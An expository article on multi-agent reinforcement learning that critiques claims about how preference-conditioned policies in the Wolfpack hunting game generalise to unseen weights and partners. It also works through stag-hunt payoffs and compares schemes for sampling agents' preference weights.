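# Generalisation of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies to unseen preferences and to partners of different cooperativeness

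## What does it mean to generalise to another agent's preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment. The standard model is the stochastic game, in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. Any other agent in the same episode is a partner, whether it learns or follows a script, and whether its interests agree or conflict with the agent's own.

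The simplest way to train in such a game is to let each agent learn as if its partners were part of the environment. The agent then learns only from playing with its training partners. In self-play, where those partners are copies of the agent or learn alongside it, a policy can score well in training but fail with other partners.

One remedy is to vary the agents' preferences. O'Callaghan and Mannion did this in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2021). They trained simulated wolves in a hunting game called Wolfpack while redrawing each wolf's preferences at random, and concluded that the wolves generalised to partners with any type of behaviour. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what "preferences" and "generalise" mean, and each word can mean several things.

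### Rewards, weights and a commute

Many tasks have more than one objective. In multi-objective reinforcement learning the environment returns a reward vector r, with one entry for each objective, and the agent has a preference vector w. The entries of w are its weights; they are non-negative and usually add up to 1. The agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results:

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

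This step, linear scalarisation, turns the vector back into the single number that ordinary reinforcement learning needs.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give an example with two rewards. Two commuters each choose between a taxi and a train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time; a train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. If both commuters take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each. Cost and time are both bad, so the reward vectors are (−20, −10) for a taxi alone, (−10, −10) for a shared taxi and (−5, −30) for the train. Rădulescu and colleagues leave the commuters' weights open. Three possible settings give these values of w·r:

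| Weights (cost, time) | Shared taxi | Taxi alone | Train | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −10 | −15 | −17.5 | taxi, whatever the partner does |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −10 | −17 | −12.5 | taxi if the partner takes one, otherwise train |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −10 | −19 | −7.5 | train, whatever the partner does |

The commuters in the top and bottom rows can ignore each other, but the commuter in the middle row has to consider their partner. The middle commuter should take the taxi with a partner from the top row and the train with a partner from the bottom row, even though the middle commuter is the same in both cases. The partner's weights matter to this agent because they change what the partner does.

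Agents can differ in this way even when they receive identical rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore classifies multi-agent problems by who receives which rewards and whose utility function applies to those rewards.

A known limit of the linear sum is that a preference vector cannot express preferences of the form "at least this much of everything". Suppose three policies earn returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. A user who needs at least 3 on each objective wants the third policy, but no weights select it, because it scores 4 under every weighting while one of the other two always scores 5 or more. Most experiments in this field still use the linear sum because it is simple and its weights are easy to interpret.

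### One policy for many preferences

Training one weight-conditioned policy takes less computation than training a separate policy for every preference vector. The network receives the agent's own preference vector, w, as an extra input. The policy is written π(a | observation, w), the probability of taking action a given the observation and w. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. The training program draws a new w for each episode, the policy acts with that w, and the learning rule uses the same w to combine the rewards. After training, the user sets w by hand, and the behaviour should change without retraining.

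With several agents, the designer must also choose how to assign weight vectors during training. The program can draw a separate vector for each agent at the start of every episode (independent per-episode sampling), draw one vector per episode for all agents to share (shared per-episode sampling), or give each agent one vector that it keeps throughout training (fixed assignment). Only independent per-episode sampling regularly pairs an agent with partners whose weights are quite different from its own and change between episodes.

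### Three tests

A weight-conditioned policy can meet something new in three places, and reports of "generalisation" often run them together.

The agent's own preference weights may be new at test time, even if its partner stays the same. For example, an agent trained with cost weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 may be tested with 0.6. Its network then has to produce sensible behaviour for an input that lies between those it was trained on.

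The partner may instead have the new weights. In the usual set-up, the agent's network never receives the partner's vector, so the new weights affect the agent only through the partner's behaviour. If a partner at 0.6 behaves much like a partner at 0.5, the agent faces almost nothing new. Such a partner also comes from the same training and has whatever habits the agents formed together. An experiment that gives both agents the same unfamiliar vector changes the agent's own preferences and its partner's at once, so a good score is weak evidence of generalisation to either change alone.

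The most demanding test pairs the agent with a held-out partner, one whose whole policy took no part in the agent's training. This can be hard even when the partner's preference weights are familiar. For example, if two commuters both have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one training run may end with both in a shared taxi and another with both on the train, and each outcome is stable. If a commuter from one run is paired with a commuter from the other, they will choose different transport, even if each knows the other's weights exactly.

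*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) is a benchmark for this last case, with more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents on a game for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the "background population" of bots until the test. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar bots, while in others they are the minority and often have to learn the majority's conventions during the test.

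### Steerable and adaptive

An agent is steerable if its behaviour depends on its own weights, and adaptive if its behaviour depends on what its partner does. An agent can have either property without the other. A commuter that takes the taxi when its cost weight is below 0.6, and the train otherwise, is steerable but ignores other agents. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, is adaptive but can't be steered because it has no weights.

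Even steerability needs its own test. De las Heras Molins and colleagues, who call it controllability, compared a weight-conditioned policy with two policies that received no weights as input. On expected utility, a common measure in the field, an ordinary single-reward policy beat the weight-conditioned one in two of three video games, although users could not steer it. They also computed the rank correlation between weight and return for each objective, which is 1 when a higher weight always goes with a higher return and −1 when it always goes with a lower one. In Tetris the correlations ran from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake the correlation was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so raising the second weight tended to reduce the return on that objective. These results come from one selected training run per game, but they show that a policy can score well on expected utility without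 being steerable, and that it can respond as intended to the weight on one objective but not on another.

Adaptation, unlike steering, requires information about the partner. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) study games in which every agent knows the payoff vectors but not the utility that the others derive from them. An agent can then infer its partner's preferences only from the partner's actions. If it must commit before those actions reveal anything, it cannot adapt, however well it was trained.

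The agent often most needs to learn how cooperative its partner is, meaning how far the partner acts for joint gains. Cooperativeness may come from the partner's weights or from a fixed rule such as Tit-for-Tat, and the two can look alike from outside. Cooperativeness is also a matter of degree. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that no single action is "cooperate" in a game of many steps. Researchers have to measure some feature of the whole policy, such as how often it attacks a rival, and choose a threshold for calling the policy cooperative.

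### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games show exactly how much an agent can lose by misjudging its partner. Both are social dilemmas, in which acting for oneself brings a higher payoff or feels safer, but everyone is better off if everyone cooperates. The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or hunt a hare alone. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma appears beside it, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use. The numbers are the agent's own payoffs.

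| Agent's choice | Stag hunt: partner hunts | Stag hunt: partner plays safe | Prisoner's dilemma: partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt / cooperate | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Play safe / defect | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting the stag then earns 4p on average and hunting the hare earns 3, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. An agent that has no idea what its partner will do and sets p to one half expects 2 from the stag, so it should choose the hare. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both agents hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt the hare. The commuter with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 faces the same kind of game. The shared taxi corresponds to the stag, and it is worth the risk only if the partner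 also takes a taxi with a probability above roughly 0.64.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Leibo and colleagues call the first temptation greed and the second fear; the stag hunt contains only fear. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent can defect against everybody and never be wrong, so the game cannot test whether the agent can predict what its partner will do. The stag hunt can test this because the best action depends on the partner's choice.

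Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, lets another round follow with probability 0.6, and compares two strategies: always defecting, and cooperating until the other player defects. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector earns 7 and the conditional cooperator earns 4. These payoffs form a stag hunt in which conditional cooperation is the better choice only if the probability that the partner is also a conditional cooperator exceeds 2/3.

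The threshold also depends on how much an agent values its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, consider an agent that puts a weight of 1 − α on its own reward and α on its partner's. With Skyrms's payoffs, the condition for hunting becomes p > ¾(1 − α). A selfish agent (α = 0) needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt, and one that weighs both rewards equally (α = ½) needs to be only 37.5% sure. A change in preferences can therefore make an agent start hunting even if its belief about its partner stays the same. An observer who sees more hunting cannot tell from that alone whether the agent predicts its partner better or cares more about its partner's reward.

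### What counts as appropriate

Suppose an agent meets a partner that hunts 60% of the time. Under the agent's own selfish weights, its best response is to play safe, which earns it 3, compared with an average of 2.4 from hunting. But hunting is better for joint welfare. The two together earn 6.0 on average if the agent hunts and 4.2 if it plays safe, because a partner that hunts is no longer left with nothing. The best action under selfish weights differs from the best action for joint welfare whenever the partner's probability of hunting is between 3/8 and 3/4.

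Another standard is protection against exploitation. An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does, which is 3 in the stag hunt and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the joint payoff from 2 to 4 but leaves the cooperator with 0, so an agent cannot both maximise joint welfare and protect itself.

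In 2004 Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to reconcile several of these demands by applying each to a different kind of partner. Against a chosen class of opponents, the agent's average payoff should be close to that of the best response. In self-play it should be close to that of a good equilibrium, which is 4 in the stag hunt. Against everyone else it should not fall noticeably below the security level. This is sensible, but the agent has to discover which kind of partner it faces, and their algorithm spends many rounds at the start doing so. A policy that meets a stranger for one short episode does not have enough rounds for this.

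"Best response" can mean a response to a partner's past actions or to the partner's policy. Powers and Shoham give the example of a partner that plays Tit-for-Tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the agent treats the partner's record of play as fixed and responds to it as well as possible, it defects every time and soon earns 1 per round. If it responds to the partner's policy, which reacts to what the agent does, it cooperates and earns 3 per round. Only the second kind of best response rewards reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not.

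What counts as generalising depends largely on the choice of measure. Agapiou and colleagues score the tested agents by their own average return, partly because the total return of all players is always zero in a purely competitive game and so cannot distinguish between agents. They propose the return of the background population as a secondary measure, to catch agents that do well at the expense of others. O'Callaghan and Mannion write that their wolves "generalise to an appropriate level of cooperativeness or competitiveness", but do not define "appropriate". The claim refers to curves in which the rate of joint captures rises with the wolves' own weight on joint captures. These curves are evidence that the weights steer the wolves' behaviour, which meets only the least demanding standard, that agents act on their own preferences. Showing a best response to the partner, a gain in joint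 welfare or safety from exploitation would require a separate measurement for each.

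## What did the Wolfpack experiment show about weights never seen in training?

O'Callaghan and Mannion took their method from a study with a single learning agent. In *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz (2019) wanted instructors to be able to adjust the behaviour of characters in training games to each student without training a new network. Their "tunable agent" is a weight-conditioned policy that takes an image of the game as input and is rewarded for events such as collecting an item.

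One of their games takes place on an 8×8 grid with three green, three red and two yellow items. A second, scripted agent collects red items. The tunable agent has one weight for each colour and one for items that the other agent collects. Unlike the weights described so far, these can be negative. The training program draws all four at random between −20 and +20 for every episode. After 20 million steps of training, Källström and Heintz set the weights by hand to produce four characters and ran 10,000 episodes with each. For comparison, they trained a separate fixed agent for each character for 10 million steps, keeping its weights constant.

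| Character | Weight on red items | Weight on the other agent's items | Red items taken: tunable / fixed | Steps per episode: tunable / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 20 | −20 | 1.43 / 1.46 | 17.5 / 14.2 |
| Cooperative | 20 | 20 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 13.6 / 12.4 |
| Fair | 15 | 20 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 13.7 / 12.7 |
| Generous | 0 | 20 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 13.8 / 12.9 |

The tunable agent behaved much like the four fixed agents but was slower in every row. The top two rows differ only in the weight on the other agent's items, and changing it from −20 to +20 halved the number of red items the tunable agent took. In a second game, which involved crossing a busy road, the tunable agent was faster than the fixed agent with weights that favoured speed. It needed 14.2 steps on average, while the fixed agent needed 28.7 because it often took a long detour.

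These tests give little evidence about how policies handle new preferences or new partners. The program drew training weights from the whole range, so training probably included many vectors similar to those in the table, even if it rarely included the exact ones. Källström and Heintz left transfer to unseen weights for future work. The other agent followed the same script in training and testing, so the tests included no new partners.

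### A hunt with four rewards

O'Callaghan and Mannion replaced the scripted agent with a second learner. They used a simplified version of Wolfpack, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. To shorten training, O'Callaghan and Mannion reduced the grid from 20×20 squares to 16×16 with some obstacles, and gave each wolf an image of the whole grid instead of only the part ahead of it.

Two wolves and one prey start on random empty squares. At each time step, each stays where it is or moves one square up, down, left or right. The prey moves at random. The episode ends when a wolf catches the prey by moving onto its square, or after 150 steps. A catch is a team capture if the other wolf is within three squares of the prey at that moment, counting horizontal and vertical moves, and a lone capture otherwise. On an open grid, 25 squares lie within that distance, about a tenth of the total,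 so even a partner moving at random would turn roughly one capture in ten into a team capture.

| Reward | When a wolf receives it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Step | −1 at every time step | 0.005 |
| Wall | −1 for hitting an obstacle or the edge | 0.025 |
| Lone capture | +1 for catching the prey with no other wolf within three squares | 0 to 0.97 |
| Team capture | +1 for being within three squares, along with another wolf, when either catches the prey | 0.97 minus the lone-capture weight |

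During training, the lone-capture weight took one of five evenly spaced values: 0, 0.2425, 0.485, 0.7275 or 0.97. A fully cooperative wolf (weight 0) gains nothing from catching the prey alone, while a fully competitive wolf (weight 0.97) gains nothing from a team capture. Full competitiveness is therefore more extreme than ordinary selfishness, because a selfish wolf would gain from either kind of capture.

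### The training algorithm

Each wolf has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, assuming that the wolf acts well afterwards. The input is the last three frames of the game, in which the wolf is blue, the other wolf green and the prey red. Two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, process the frames. The network then joins the wolf's weight vector to their output, and further layers use both to estimate the return from each of the five actions.

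Training lasts 80,000 episodes, and each episode runs as follows:

1. The program draws one of the five weight settings for each wolf separately. This is independent per-episode sampling. It gives 25 possible pairs of settings, and each pair comes up about 3,200 times.
2. At every time step, each wolf takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate for its image and weights.
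3. The program stores the image, the action, the reward vector, the next image and the weights in that wolf's memory, which holds the latest 6,000 steps.
4. At the end of the episode the program lowers ε, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 over roughly the first quarter of training.
5. From the 51st episode on, the program also picks 64 stored steps at random for each wolf and adjusts the network's parameters to bring its estimates closer to their targets.

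For a wolf with weights w that took action a in state s, received rewards r and reached state s′, the target for the estimate Q(s, w, a) is

w·r + 0.99 × (the highest Q(s′, w, a′) over all next actions a′).

The discount factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Neither network receives the other wolf's weights or rewards, and the partner appears only as a moving green square.

O'Callaghan and Mannion also trained fixed agents, some fully cooperative and some fully competitive. Each trained beside a tunable wolf, so it too met partners with varied behaviour.

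### Unseen weights between the trained ones

In the simplest test, O'Callaghan and Mannion gave both tunable wolves the same weights and ran 250 episodes at each of a range of settings, including several not used in training. The rates of team capture and lone capture each rose with their respective weights. The change was also visible in recordings, where competitive wolves ran straight for the prey, while cooperative wolves usually moved towards each other first and then approached it together, often by different routes around an obstacle. A rate measured over 250 episodes can be off by up to about six percentage points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two neighbouring settings.

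The networks responded sensibly to weights not used in training, but those weights were close to the trained ones. Although the weight vector has four entries, two never changed and the other two always added up to 0.97, so every test setting lies on one line between fully competitive and fully cooperative. No setting on that line is more than about 0.12 from a trained value. The order of a wolf's preferences changes only at 0.485, where both kinds of capture are worth the same, and 0.485 was one of the trained values. In every unseen setting, a wolf therefore had to rank the two kinds of capture the same way as in at least one of the neighbouring trained settings.

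What does change between neighbouring settings is how long it pays to wait for a partner. Suppose a wolf stands next to the prey. It can make a lone capture now, worth L by its weights, or wait k steps for a certain team capture, worth T. With the step penalty and the factor of 0.99 included, waiting pays if

0.99ᵏ × (T + 0.495) > L + 0.495.

| Lone-capture weight (L) | Team-capture weight (T) | Used in training? | Longest wait that pays, in steps |
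|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | yes | about 108 |
| 0.121 | 0.849 | no | about 78 |
| 0.2425 | 0.7275 | yes | about 50 |
| 0.364 | 0.606 | no | about 25 |
| 0.485 | 0.485 | yes | 0 |

The right answer at each unseen setting is almost exactly halfway between the answers at its trained neighbours, so a network that learned the trained settings well would get the rest right by interpolating linearly between them. In this simplified situation, at least, Wolfpack tests about the easiest kind of generalisation, and other games may not be as smooth.

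The curves also do not show whether the wolves cooperated by the right amount. To check this, O'Callaghan and Mannion could have trained a fixed agent at one of the unseen settings and compared it with the tunable wolf. They trained fixed agents only at the two ends of the line, and both of those values were used in training the tunable wolf. The rank correlation that de las Heras Molins and colleagues used would not answer the question, because it does not measure how steeply a curve rises.

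Malerba and Mannion (2021) extended the tunable deep Q-network beyond the linear sum, testing it with a wide range of non-linear utility functions, which can set a minimum for every objective. This widens the range of preferences an agent can have, which is a separate matter from how it copes with another agent's preferences.

### Different weights for each wolf

O'Callaghan and Mannion then varied the two wolves' weights independently. They ran 250 episodes for each combination and plotted the team-capture rates as a heatmap, with one wolf's cooperativeness on each axis. The rate rose when either wolf became more cooperative, even if the other wolf's weights stayed the same. In *Tunable Behaviours in Sequential Social Dilemmas using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of the experiment, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) take this as proof that the networks learned no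 assumption about how the other wolf behaves. In the longer paper, they conclude that the networks "generalise to encounters of any type of behaviour".

The heatmap is good evidence that each wolf can be steered separately, but it doesn't show that the wolves adapt to each other, because two wolves that ignored each other could produce the same pattern. Suppose each wolf goes to a meeting place with a probability that depends only on its own weights, and they make a team capture whenever both turn up. If wolf A goes half the time and wolf B goes 30% of the time, the team-capture rate is 15%. If B's weights change so that it goes 80% of the time, the rate rises to 40%, although A behaves as before. To show that A adapts to B, the researchers would have to keep A's weights fixed, change B's, and measure what A does differently, such as how long it waits near the prey. They could also compare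 A's return with that of a network trained only against that version of B.

The wolves had some information they could use to adapt to a partner, since three frames show where the partner is and which way it has just moved. But a cooperative wolf may hardly need it. It can follow the prey, which never flees, and catch it as soon as the other wolf comes within three squares. This works with either kind of partner, because a cooperative one will come to join the hunt and a competitive one will come to catch the prey for itself.

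The range of partners was also narrow. The two networks had trained together for 80,000 episodes, so each wolf in the heatmap faced the partner it had always had, with different weights. "Any type of behaviour" therefore covers only what that one network does along a single line of weights, and not a partner that stands still, blocks the way or follows a fixed rule.

### A third wolf and a pair of copies

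Two other tests did bring in new partners. In one, O'Callaghan and Mannion added a third wolf from a training run with a different random seed. The image now contained two green squares, which the networks had never encountered. All three wolves had the same weights, and the capture rates again followed those weights. Captures with all three wolves nearby were rarer than captures with two. O'Callaghan and Mannion attribute this to training, which contained only two-wolf captures, and to the lack of extra reward for a third wolf. Getting three wolves close to the prey at the same moment is also harder than getting two there.

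This is a harder test than the heatmap, because the third wolf took no part in the others' training. However, it changes the number of wolves as well as the partner, and a third wolf makes it more likely that some partner will be nearby when the prey is caught. The result shows that steering still works when the image looks unfamiliar, but it is much weaker evidence that a wolf can work with a partner it hasn't trained with.

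The other test was accidental. O'Callaghan and Mannion put two copies of the same network on the grid to find out how well two fixed cooperative agents hunt together. The copies caught far less than the tunable pair. Recordings showed that this was because the two wolves often moved onto the same square, where only one of them was visible in the image. Both networks then received a picture with no partner in it, so they kept choosing the same action and moving together until the episode ended. A wolf that values only team captures has no incentive to approach the prey when it sees no partner. Competitive copies tended to keep apart, so they did not have this problem.

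O'Callaghan and Mannion then trained two more fixed agents with different seeds. When they paired each agent with a different network instead of a copy of itself, the failure disappeared. The fixed agents had all trained with tunable wolves and not with each other, so these pairings are the closest the experiment comes to a test with held-out partners. Their success is some evidence that a wolf can hunt with a partner from another run of the same method.

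The fixed cooperative agent in the failed pairing had trained with a partner whose weights varied, but this variety did not prepare it for a partner that moved exactly as it did. The hunt stopped when the partner vanished from the image, which is the experiment's clearest sign that a wolf's behaviour depends on its partner. However, the wolf was responding to where its partner was, which requires no knowledge of what the partner prefers.

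Partners that learn together can become even more closely fitted to each other if training also sets their preferences. O'Callaghan and Mannion set the weights by hand and suggested that future agents might adjust their own. In two studies from 2026, agents that shared a team goal learned their weights during training. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, four simulated predators chasing two prey learned different weights for pursuing each prey and for staying safe. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agents' weights started close to the team's and diverged during training. Such a division of roles can help the team that learned it. But if two predators from different teams had both specialised in the same prey, pairing them could leave the other prey unhunted.

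### Cooperation paid against every partner

The last test checked whether this version of Wolfpack is a social dilemma. The usual definition, which Leibo and colleagues apply to games of many steps, uses four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. A social dilemma requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and also either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

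O'Callaghan and Mannion ran 250 episodes for each pairing of fully cooperative and fully competitive wolves. A cooperative wolf's payoff was its team-capture rate, and a competitive wolf's payoff was its lone-capture rate. Cooperating gave a wolf a higher payoff with either type of partner, so neither greed nor fear gave it a reason to compete. They acknowledge that the game they measured therefore does not meet the conditions for a social dilemma. They add that Leibo and colleagues also found some reward settings without a dilemma, and that wolves with intermediate weights might have produced different payoffs.

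The way payoffs are counted partly explains this result. An episode contains at most one capture. If each competitive wolf counts only its own lone captures, two of them can average at most one half each, whereas two cooperative wolves both count every team capture. In a mixed pair, an episode with a team capture for the cooperator leaves no lone capture for its partner, so T + S cannot exceed 1. Greed is then possible only if R + S is below 1, which rules it out whenever two cooperators catch the prey together in nearly every episode.

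The two payoffs also measure different things. A wolf that switches from cooperating to defecting in this table changes its preferences as well as its behaviour, because it stops counting team captures and starts counting lone ones. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, matched cooperative and defecting policies in the same game and compared the rewards they earned. The Wolfpack payoffs therefore don't show whether a wolf with given weights would do better by hunting alone.

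If cooperation is best against every partner, a wolf does not need to work out which kind it has met, just as a selfish agent does not need to in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. O'Callaghan and Mannion motivated their study by the risk that a competitive opponent might exploit an agent trained always to cooperate, but the payoffs they measured show no such risk.

Other hunting games do penalise misjudgement. In the version of Wolfpack in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), the prey learns to avoid capture. At least two hunters must stand next to it to catch it, and a hunter that stands there alone loses 0.5. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses a stag hunt in which a stag may maul a lone hunter, the worst outcome in the game. O'Callaghan and Mannion suggested training the prey to escape, which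 would make lone captures very difficult and might change how the wolves treat each other.

The payoff tables were also meant to compare tunable wolves with fixed ones, and they are more useful for this purpose. Excluding the pairs of copies, the fixed agents had slightly higher capture rates in every pairing. With 250 episodes per pairing, a small gap in any one of them could be chance, but the direction is consistent and agrees with what Källström and Heintz found in most of their comparisons. Using one network for the whole range of weights seems to reduce performance a little at the two ends.

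### The credit for independent sampling

O'Callaghan and Mannion call the heatmap result a direct consequence of drawing each wolf's weights separately. This is plausible, since if the wolves had shared one draw per episode, each would have trained only with partners whose weights matched its own. But they did not train a pair of wolves with shared draws for comparison. Wolves that ignored their partners would produce a rising heatmap under either method, so the pattern alone cannot show that separate draws caused it.

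## What does drawing each agent's weights separately in every episode contribute?

A theoretical comparison of the three sampling schemes shows what separate draws could have added in Wolfpack. Let V(w, w′) be the expected return, calculated with its own weights, of an agent with preference vector w whose partner has vector w′. Each scheme trains the agent to increase a different average of V. The last two columns of the table apply the schemes to a case with two agents, five possible vectors and the 80,000 episodes of the Wolfpack training.

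| Scheme | What training increases | Pairs of vectors visited | Episodes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | V(w₁, w₂) for one pair | 1 | 80,000 |
| Shared per-episode sampling | average of V(w, w) over all w | 5 | 16,000 |
| Independent per-episode sampling | average of V(w, w′) over all w and all w′ | 25 | 3,200 |

The pairs of weight vectors can be laid out on a five-by-five grid, with the agent's own vector down the side and its partner's along the top. Fixed assignment covers one cell, drawing one vector for both agents covers the diagonal, and drawing each agent's vector separately covers the whole grid. The first Wolfpack test gave both wolves the same weights, so it covered only the diagonal, and a pair trained with shared draws would probably have passed it too.

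The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Five weight vectors give 125 combinations for three agents and 3,125 for five, so a run of 80,000 episodes with five agents averages about 26 episodes per combination. Shared sampling, which gives every agent the same vector, produces only five combinations however many agents there are. In self-play driving, some training programs draw reward weights for every vehicle, and a run can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

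*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) gives a general form for separate draws. Each agent has a "supertype", a probability distribution from which its "type" is drawn at the start of every episode. The type is part of the agent's state and stays constant until the episode ends. Independent sampling is the case where every agent has the same supertype, and fixed assignment is the case where each supertype allows only one type. Shared sampling doesn't fit this form because a single draw sets the weights of all agents.

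### The false cue

Under shared sampling, an agent always has the same weights as its partner during training, so the network can learn to infer the partner's weights from the agent's own. This inference fails when the agent meets a partner with different weights. Under independent sampling, an agent's own weights carry no information about its partner's, so it can learn about its partner only from what the partner does.

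The stag hunt illustrates how the false cue can reduce payoffs. Suppose half of all agents are team-minded and get the usual payoffs of 4 for catching a stag together, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The other half give the stag so little weight that they always hunt the hare.

A team-minded agent trained with shared draws meets only team-minded partners. If training leads them to the better of their two equilibria, they always hunt. With mixed partners, such an agent earns 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2.

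When each agent's weights are drawn separately, at most half of an agent's partners hunt, which is below the three-quarters needed to make hunting worthwhile. An agent that cannot tell its partners apart before choosing therefore learns to play safe and earns 3. If team-minded agents can recognise one another, they hunt together and play safe with everyone else, earning 3.5 on average.

| Team-minded agent | With a partner that hunts | With a partner that plays safe | Average |
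|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with shared draws | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with independent draws, cannot tell partners apart | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained with independent draws, can tell partners apart | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Drawing each agent's weights separately removes the false cue, which is worth 1 point here. Gaining the remaining half point requires information about the partner, which no sampling scheme can provide by itself.

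These gains depend on how many partners hunt. If a share q of them hunt, an agent that always hunts earns 4q on average. The best policy that ignores the partner earns the larger of 4q and 3, and an agent that recognises its partner earns 3 + q. When 25% of partners hunt, the three averages are 1, 3 and 3.25, so nearly all of the gain comes from removing the cue. When 90% hunt, the averages are 3.6, 3.6 and 3.9, so removing the cue gains nothing.

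Independent draws can also lower rewards. When two team-minded agents meet, they earn 4 each if they were trained with shared draws, but only 3 each if they were trained with independent draws and cannot recognise each other. A test with matched weights would therefore favour shared draws.

A false cue about its partner harms an agent only if the agent's best action depends on that partner. In Wolfpack, cooperating was the best choice with either kind of partner, so a wolf that wrongly expected a cooperative partner would still have chosen the right action. Training with shared draws might therefore have made no difference.

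An agent that watches its partner could in principle ignore the cue, but shared sampling gives it little practice at this. A team-minded agent would see its partner go for the hare only early in training or when the partner occasionally moves at random. Independent sampling makes such episodes common, so the agent can learn to recognise and respond to them.

### Variety, independence and redrawing

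Sampling each agent's weights independently in every episode combines three features that an experiment could change separately. The weights vary, each agent's weights are independent of its partner's, and the program redraws them in every episode.

Because the weights stay constant within an episode, a partner's early moves are evidence about its later ones. Redrawing the weights at every step would make that evidence much less useful. Redrawing them too rarely could make the network forget how to behave with other pairs of weights. A wolf's memory has room for only 40 full-length episodes, so if the weights stayed the same for 1,000 episodes, it would soon contain only episodes with the current pair.

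An agent can meet varied partners even if every agent's weights stay fixed, as long as each has its own preferences and new groups are drawn from a large population for each episode. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents this way in groups of five, which allows 142,506 different groups.

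Their agents have a "Social Value Orientation", a term from psychology for how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. It takes the form of a target angle: 0° means that all reward should go to the agent itself, 45° that the agent and the others should receive equal amounts, and 90° that all of it should go to the others. At each step the agent maximises

own reward − c × |target angle − actual angle|,

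where the actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and c sets how much a deviation costs. This is a social preference but not a linear preference vector, because the penalty depends on the ratio of the rewards.

The populations played two games with apples. In HarvestPatch, apples regrow only while others remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same angle, and 80 mixed ones, in which the angles varied around a mean. The table gives the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

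| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

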